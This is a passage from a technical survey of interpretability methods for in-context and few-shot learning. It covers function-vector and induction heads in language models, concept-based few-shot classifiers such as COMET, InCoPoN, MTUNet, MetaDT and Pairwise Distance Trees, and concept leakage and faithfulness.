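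Opiełka and colleagues also looked for heads whose outputs are similar whenever two prompts demonstrate the same mapping, even in different formats. The "concept vectors" they built from these heads raised the probability of "sweet" by 49, 54 and 35 points for the three formats, but had almost no effect when the prompt contained no demonstrations. In all four models, none of the five best heads of this kind were among the five with the strongest causal effect, so the more general representation was not the one that mainly produced the answers.

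### Heads that serve many mappings

A list of attention heads can be more general than any one vector, because the same heads may carry many mappings. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) proposed induction heads as the main mechanism of in-context learning. When a token appears again, an induction head attends to what followed it the first time and makes that continuation more likely. For example, after "Harry Potter" has appeared once, a second "Harry" makes "Potter" more likely. This alone would not produce "dirty" in the antonym prompt, because neither "clean" nor "dirty" appears in the earlier examples.

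Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored every head for induction on repeated random sequences, and for its function-vector effect using the method of Todd and colleagues. In seven models, the top 2% of heads on one score shared no heads with the top 2% on the other, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%. However, the top heads of one kind usually ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other score.

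This correlation can mislead because some induction heads are also function-vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt disabled induction heads by replacing their outputs with averages, accuracy on few-shot prompts fell, as in earlier studies. But when they spared the induction heads that were also among the top function-vector heads, disabling the rest did about as little damage as disabling random heads in models with more than a billion parameters. Disabling function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy considerably. They measured accuracy on 19 mappings they had not used to choose the heads.

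The earlier case for induction heads also rested on a different measure, which was how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models above 345 million parameters, induction heads affected this measure more than function-vector heads did, so both lines of work can be right about what they measured. Model size also matters, since the two kinds of head were about equally important in the smallest model.

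Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads. In the Pythia models, whose training checkpoints are available, induction appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector behaviour after about 16,000. Some heads changed from induction to function-vector behaviour, but none changed the other way. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism.

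Newer results support the importance of function-vector heads. When Opiełka and colleagues moved activations from prompts in one format to prompts in another, the same heads had the largest effects, although the vectors those heads produced differed between formats. The newest models in that study date from 2024, so the finding may not hold for current ones.

These heads are less uniform in how they affect the answer. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Han-yu Wang (2026) studied three Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The prompts labelled pairs of numbers A or B according to a hidden rule, such as "A if the sum is above 7". Wang selected heads that respond to the demonstrated labels, a slightly different criterion from the one Todd and colleagues used. Some of these heads, the "writers", supported the right answer, while others, the "cancellers", opposed it. Switching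 off the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and type of rule.

In the smallest model, on one type of rule, removing the writers lowered the log-probability advantage of the right answer by 0.25, removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29, and removing both left it unchanged. Someone who tested only the whole group would have concluded that these heads do nothing, because their opposite effects cancelled out, as the +0.4 and −0.4 did in the colour-matching network. However, the models were barely better than guessing on some of these rules. The smallest got 54.6% right with the cancellers and 61.4% without them, so the balance may be different in models that have mastered a mapping.

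Han-yu Wang then tested the heads on antonyms. A group that had worked against the right answer on number rules supported it on antonym prompts, but worked against it again on prompts about capital cities. An analyst can thus use a list of heads to decide where to look across many mappings, but still has to test each mapping to learn whether a head helps or harms.

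## Few-shot models built to be readable as a whole

The methods described so far try to explain a finished model. A developer can instead build a few-shot learner from parts that mean the same thing in every task. If one part always compares bills and another always compares wings, explanations of a grosbeak task and a sparrow task use the same vocabulary. This makes the vocabulary global, and only the influence of each part is specific to a particular answer.

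### Comparing birds part by part

Cao, Brbić and Leskovec (2020), in *Concept Learners for Few-Shot Learning*, extended Prototypical Networks in this way. Their model, COMET, makes a separate comparison for each concept. On bird photographs the concepts are 15 body parts, such as the beak, wing and tail, whose positions people had marked in each picture. COMET draws a box of fixed size around each part and keeps the features inside it. It averages the beak features of a class's support photographs into a beak prototype, measures how far the query's beak is from it, and does the same for the other parts. Another concept always covers the whole picture. If dⱼ(x, k) is the distance for concept j between query x and class k, the probability of class k is

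p(k | x) = exp(−Σⱼ dⱼ(x, k)) / Σₖ′ exp(−Σⱼ dⱼ(x, k′)).

Because the distances add up, the model's preference for one class over another splits exactly into one term per concept:

log [p(grosbeak | x) / p(tanager | x)] = Σⱼ [dⱼ(x, tanager) − dⱼ(x, grosbeak)].

The table shows this for a query with invented distances and only four concepts.

| Concept | Distance to grosbeak | Distance to tanager | Contribution to choosing grosbeak |
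|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 0.5 | 1.7 | +1.2 |
| Breast | 0.4 | 0.6 | +0.2 |
| Wing | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Whole picture | 1.0 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Total | 2.1 | 3.3 | +1.2 |

The total of 1.2 means that COMET gives "grosbeak" about 3.3 times the probability of "tanager", almost entirely because of the beak. Cao and colleagues use a different importance score, the inverse of the distance to a given class. In this example it would rank the wing first, although the wing matches both species equally well and so has no effect on the choice. The last column explains the choice better, and an analyst can calculate it without running the model again.

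Cao and colleagues produce a global explanation by averaging each concept's distance over all queries of a class. They tested this on mouse cells, using 190 groups of genes with a shared function as concepts and test cells from organs absent from training. For each cell type, the 20 highest-ranked groups included on average 71% of those that a separate statistical analysis had found distinctive. This shows that the rankings agree with biology, but not that they are faithful to the model. For the birds, the beak, belly and forehead most often ranked as important.

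COMET's concepts, unlike SINEX's regions, are the same in every photograph, so they are easy to count across tasks. An analyst could run COMET on 1,000 random tasks and count how often the beak contributed most to the winning class's lead over the runner-up. This would show which parts of the bird matter, but not which features of those parts the model uses. An ordinary opaque network computes the features inside each box, so the comparison of breasts could depend on colour, stripes or outline, and the analyst couldn't tell whether the model relies on red plumage.

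SiameseConceptNetworks, one of the readable models in Fedele's thesis, come closer to answering that question. They represent each image by human-defined semantic concepts and can produce explanations such as "same bill shape, different head pattern". The thesis's abstract calls their few-shot accuracy competitive across benchmarks. The concept definitions stay the same for all tasks, but each list of shared and differing concepts applies to only one pair of images.

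*Interpretable Few-Shot Image Classification via Prototypical Concept-Guided Mixture of LoRA Experts* (2025) takes a related approach using a learned concept space. The model summarises each new class by the concepts found in its support images and assigns the query to the class with the highest cosine similarity. All its parameters stay frozen on new classes, so it computes each concept the same way in every task.

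### Finding the parts in a new photograph

COMET requires the locations of the beak and other parts in the query photograph as well as in the support photographs. A birdwatcher would have to mark up to 15 points on her photograph before the model could identify the species. In *Interpretable Concept-Based Prototypical Networks for Few-Shot Learning*, Zarei and Komeili (2022) object to this requirement and propose InCoPoN, a model that finds the parts in the query on its own.

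For each part, InCoPoN trains a small classifier to distinguish the features at the part's marked position from those elsewhere in the picture. To find the beak in a new query, for example, the beak classifier scores every position, and InCoPoN takes the highest-scoring one. It then compares the query's beak with each class's beak prototype, as COMET does. All parts share the network's early layers, but each part has its own final layer, so the network can share general features and still treat a beak differently from a wing.

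Zarei and Komeili also criticise COMET for weighting every concept equally, even when the corresponding part is hidden. InCoPoN uses a weighted average of the distances, meant to give more weight to parts the classifier is surer of. The paper defines the weight as the inverse of the classifier's probability, which would give those parts less weight, so the definition is probably a mistake. Weighting raised accuracy from 77.2% to 78.6% with five examples per class, but only from 57.6% to 57.9% with one.

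Whoever sets up a new task still has to mark the parts in the support photographs, which takes up to 75 points for a 5-way 1-shot task. Training needs far more points. The whole bird collection has 11,788 photographs with up to 176,820 part positions, though only some of these are from the training species.

### A vocabulary without names

*MTUNet* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) avoids such labels by letting the network find its own visual patterns. On miniImageNet, it learns seven patterns from photographs of seven training categories, using only the category labels. For a new photograph, it computes an attention map for each pattern, showing where the pattern responds. The patterns compete for each position, so they pick out different things. MTUNet averages the maps and uses the result to condense the photograph into one list of features. A second network takes the lists for the query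 and a support photograph and returns a matching score between 0 and 1.

In a task that included the category "horizontal bar", one pattern responded to the gymnast's head and another to the hands gripping the bar, in both the support photograph and the query. Wang, Li and colleagues supplied these descriptions by looking at the maps. A reader would have to look at many more photographs to tell whether the second pattern responds to hands, to skin or to anything touching a bar.

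MTUNet also adjusts its seven patterns to each photograph over several rounds before it produces the final maps, so different photographs share only the starting patterns. It then averages the maps before comparing photographs, so a reader can't split the matching score into contributions from individual patterns, the way they can with COMET's concepts. The maps show which parts of a photograph the model used, but the reader has to guess which pattern decided the match.

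Even so, they can expose a mistake. In one task, a photograph of a goose scored 81% as a match for a beetle. Wang, Li and colleagues suggest that one of the patterns responds to black regions and that the model relied on it alone for the goose. This explanation is based on a single task, but it is easy to test by lightening the goose in the photograph and rerunning the model.

The vocabulary also depends on which categories supply the patterns. Wang, Li and colleagues retrained the pattern module on 50 random selections of seven categories, and accuracy varied across the selections. A description of what the patterns detect in one trained network might therefore not fit another trained by the same method.

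### Decision trees for classes and for distances

*MetaDT* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) takes its vocabulary from WordNet, a database that groups words by kind. The five classes of a task and the broader categories above them form a decision tree. At each branch, the model estimates how likely the photograph is to belong to each category below. It multiplies these probabilities down the tree, so 0.7 for "dog" and then 0.6 for "Dalmatian" among dogs gives "Dalmatian" an overall probability of 0.42. When MetaDT mistook a malamute for an African hunting dog, the tree showed that the model had taken the wrong branch below "canine".

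MetaDT's branch names are shared across tasks, but it infers the weights behind them for each task and adapts them to the support set in 50 or more steps. Without this adaptation, accuracy on 5-way 1-shot tasks from miniImageNet fell from 69.1% to 57.0%. How the model identifies a "canine" therefore depends largely on the task, and the features it uses at each branch remain opaque.

Pairwise Distance Trees apply the idea to the comparison itself. Fedele, Cascione and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Instance-Based Learning through Pairwise Distance Trees*, build one from a table of examples as follows:

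1. Pair every row with every row, including itself, in both orders. With n rows, this gives n² pairs.
2. Calculate the distance of each pair with the formula that the tree is to replace.
3. Describe each pair by the values of both rows, by the absolute difference in every column, or by both.
4. Train a decision tree to predict the distance from this description. Each leaf returns the average distance of the training pairs that end up in it.
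5. Use the tree instead of the formula to find the examples nearest to a new row.

To limit the work, they recommend using about a fifth of the rows for training. With 1,600 rows, this reduces the pairs from 2.56 million to 102,400.

Suppose the table lists measurements of birds. One path through the tree might cover pairs whose beak lengths differ by at most 3 mm, wing lengths by more than 10 mm and weights by at most 5 g. If three training pairs reached the leaf at the end of that path, with distances of 1.6, 1.9 and 2.2, the leaf returns their mean, 1.9. The tree is global because it handles every pair, including pairs of species that were not in the table, while the path explains the distance for one pair.

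The differences in step 3 let a single condition compare both birds, like the "same breast colour" feature in the GLocalX example. On nine small datasets, trees given only the values of the two rows accounted for 66% of the variation in distances. Adding the differences raised this to 91% and increased the accuracy of the resulting classifier from 70.0% to 80.8%.

Fedele, Cascione and colleagues also tried forcing the tree to treat both rows alike. If it tests whether the first beak is at most 15 mm long, it must next apply the same test to the second beak. This constraint makes a path easier to read. It lowered accuracy for trees that lacked the differences, but had almost no effect on trees that had them, which mostly split on differences anyway.

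Fedele, Cascione and colleagues used 20 ordinary datasets of 150 to 4,600 rows, on subjects such as flowers, tumours and spam. They trained on 80% of each dataset, and the test rows belonged to the same classes as the training rows, so these were not few-shot tests. The formula they copied was Euclidean distance, which involves no learning. They mention images, time series and classes without any examples as future work.

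The table gives the accuracy of a classifier that takes a majority vote among the five nearest examples.

| Distance | Nine small datasets | Eleven larger datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean formula | 87.7% | 75.6% |
| Tree up to 16 levels deep | 84.2% | 67.7% |
| Tree up to 8 levels deep | 79.9% | 60.8% |

The loss was moderate on the small datasets and substantial on the larger ones. Another classifier, which first selects representative examples, showed no loss on the larger datasets, but it was less accurate than the nearest-example vote with the Euclidean formula.

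The more accurate trees are also hard to read as a whole. A tree with 16 levels can have up to 65,536 leaves, compared with 256 for eight levels. A reader can follow the path of one pair but not take in all the others, so in practice a deep tree mainly provides local explanations. Ties would be another problem in few-shot tasks. If the query's pair with the grosbeak and its pair with the tanager end up in the same leaf, both pairs get the same distance and the tree cannot choose between the two birds.

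### Accuracy and labels

The next table lists the designs that have published results on few-shot tasks. Each cell gives the accuracy on 5-way tasks, first with one example per class and then with five. The bird results for COMET, InCoPoN and the Prototypical Network come from small networks with four convolutional layers.

| Model and dataset | Readable model | Opaque counterpart | Information needed besides class labels |
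|---|---|---|---|
| COMET, birds | 67.9 / 85.3 | Prototypical Network, 57.1 / 76.1 | Part positions in all photographs, including queries |
| COMET with automatic landmarks, birds | 64.8 / 82.0 | Prototypical Network, 57.1 / 76.1 | None |
| InCoPoN, birds | 57.9 / 78.6 | Prototypical Network, 57.1 / 76.1 | Part positions in training and support photographs |
| MTUNet, miniImageNet | 56.1 / 71.9 | No matched model | None |
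| MetaDT, miniImageNet | 69.1 / 83.4 | Cosine classifier, 67.0 / 84.5 | Class names and WordNet |

Cao and colleagues conclude that COMET does not trade accuracy for interpretability. It leads the opaque models by a large margin on the birds, but they did not receive the part positions. Zarei and Komeili consider a direct comparison with COMET potentially unfair for this reason. When they kept the marked positions in the queries and gave COMET their own network design, it reached 71.9% with one example per class, 14 points more than InCoPoN. Most of this gap probably arises because InCoPoN has to find the parts itself.

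COMET may also benefit from combining many comparisons, regardless of what each one compares. An opaque ensemble of five Prototypical Networks reached 64.0% and 82.3%, about the same as COMET with landmarks that a program found without human labels. So readability did not measurably reduce accuracy on these tasks, but COMET clearly outperformed opaque models only when people had marked the parts. The automatic landmarks have no names, and some fall on the background, which makes the explanations harder to use.

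Wang, Li and colleagues do not report how MTUNet's image encoder performs without the pattern module, so it is not known how much the patterns reduce accuracy. SimpleShot, an opaque method in their comparison, reached 57.8% and 80.4%. The second figure, with five examples per class, is more than eight points above MTUNet's, though a different encoder could account for part of the lead.

### Whether a beak score is about the beak

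A concept's name is useful only if the model uses the concept in the sense that people give it. The doubt is best known from concept bottleneck models, which first predict concepts from an input and then predict the class from the concepts alone. *Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) gives their training objective as

error in the class + α × (sum of the errors in the concepts),

where α sets how much the concepts matter. People have to supply the correct concepts for the training examples, and these labels are harder to get than class labels.

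The class predictor receives numeric scores, which can carry more information than the facts they are meant to represent, such as "red breast: yes". Researchers call this leakage. Suppose the model gives a red breast a score of 0.99 when the background is sky and 0.93 when it is leaves. Both count as "yes", and with the usual logarithmic error, the lower score adds only 0.063 to the concept error. If knowing the background raises the probability of the correct species from 0.5 to 0.9, the class error falls by 0.59. With α = 1, training therefore rewards the model for encoding the background in small differences between scores, although the explanation would still read "red breast".

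*A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) lists several attempts to fix leakage, including GlanceNets, described as "leak-proof" in its paper's title. The simplest remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 before predicting the class. This stops the decimals from carrying extra information, but ten concepts then allow only 1,024 different descriptions, and the model loses the degrees of certainty that might have helped it.

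COMET has more room for leakage than this example. Its loss function rewards only the correct class and does not check what the features of a concept stand for. What makes the beak comparison about beaks is the box around the beak, and several of Cao and colleagues' own design choices and results suggest that the box is not very tight:

- On the birds, COMET applies the box to the network's last layer of features, after earlier layers have already mixed information from neighbouring pixels. In the standard four-layer network, each position in that layer can draw on an area of 46 × 46 pixels in a photograph of 84 × 84. The beak features can therefore include the eye, the breast and the leaves behind the bird.
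- If a part is hidden, features of the whole picture take its place, so a "belly" score may have nothing to do with the belly.
- The whole-picture concept gives the model a way around all the named parts. When Cao and colleagues sorted photographs by this concept, the most similar ones often had similar backgrounds.
- Random concepts worked nearly as well as meaningful ones. With arbitrary groups of genes in place of real functional groups, accuracy on mouse cells fell only from 79.4% to 77.2% with one example per class. With arbitrary groups of words in news articles, it fell from 71.5% to 70.1%.

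The last result shows that good accuracy is no evidence that the model uses the concepts as named. The named concepts may still be meaningful, because Cao and colleagues kept only the random groups that COMET ranked as most important on validation data, and a random group of genes may overlap or correlate with a real one.

Some evidence also supports COMET. When Cao and colleagues sorted photographs by their beak features, the top ones had similar beaks. When they sorted chipping sparrows by belly, the belly was barely visible in the photographs furthest from the prototype. They also report that applying the boxes to the input photographs instead of the last layer gives similar accuracy, since convolutional filters work locally. The two versions may not give the same explanations, but a cautious developer can use the stricter one, which applies the boxes to the input, with little change in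 accuracy, though training takes longer.

Another reply is to let users check the concepts themselves. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* ties each concept to image parts that serve as visible evidence for it. If the evidence for "red breast" is a patch of red berries, a user can correct it. The paper reports accuracy similar to the best concept bottleneck models. As with a heatmap, the user still cannot tell which property of the part the model uses.

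An analyst can settle individual cases by editing the image. She could replace the leaves behind the grosbeak with sky and see whether the beak distance changes. She could then repaint the beak and check that the beak distance changes while the wing distance stays the same. A fixed vocabulary makes such tests worth the effort, because a fault in the beak comparison affects every task that uses it.

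### Imitating a network that already exists

A readable model's explanations cover only its own decisions. COMET could match the accuracy of the Siamese bird network and still use different features. If each answered 72% of tasks correctly, both might be right on as few as 44% of them. COMET's concepts are therefore of little help to someone who has to explain a network already in use.

She could instead train a readable model to imitate the network. Pairwise Distance Trees would work because step 2 of their construction accepts any distance. She could replace the Euclidean formula with the Siamese network's outputs, provided each photograph came with readable features such as breast colour and beak length. The imitation would be a post-hoc explanation, so she would have to measure how faithful it is to the network. Post-hoc concept bottleneck models bring a similar idea to image networks,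 and *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) examines how far to trust them.

In the Euclidean experiments on the larger datasets, the deeper trees accounted for 67% of the variation in the distances they imitated, on average. That leaves a typical error of 57% of the distances' standard deviation. In an example with tumour data, Fedele, Cascione and colleagues list the three records nearest to a malignant tumour according to a tree and according to the Euclidean formula. The tree puts its nearest record at a distance of 1.90, but the formula gives 8.90 for the same record. The true nearest record, at 4.64, is not on the tree's list. All the records on both lists were malignant, so the prediction was the same, but the tree's rules explained the distances poorly.

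The formula was easier to read here than it might seem from the tree's rules. Squared Euclidean distance is a sum with one term per column, and for the record at 8.90, a single column, the error in the measured area, makes up about 90% of the total. A Siamese network's similarity score has no such breakdown, so a faithful tree would be more useful there.

For a few-shot learner, it is more useful to measure how often the tree and the network choose the same class on 5-way tasks, with species that neither was trained on, than to look only at the average error in the distances. Even a small error can change the answer when two classes score almost equally.
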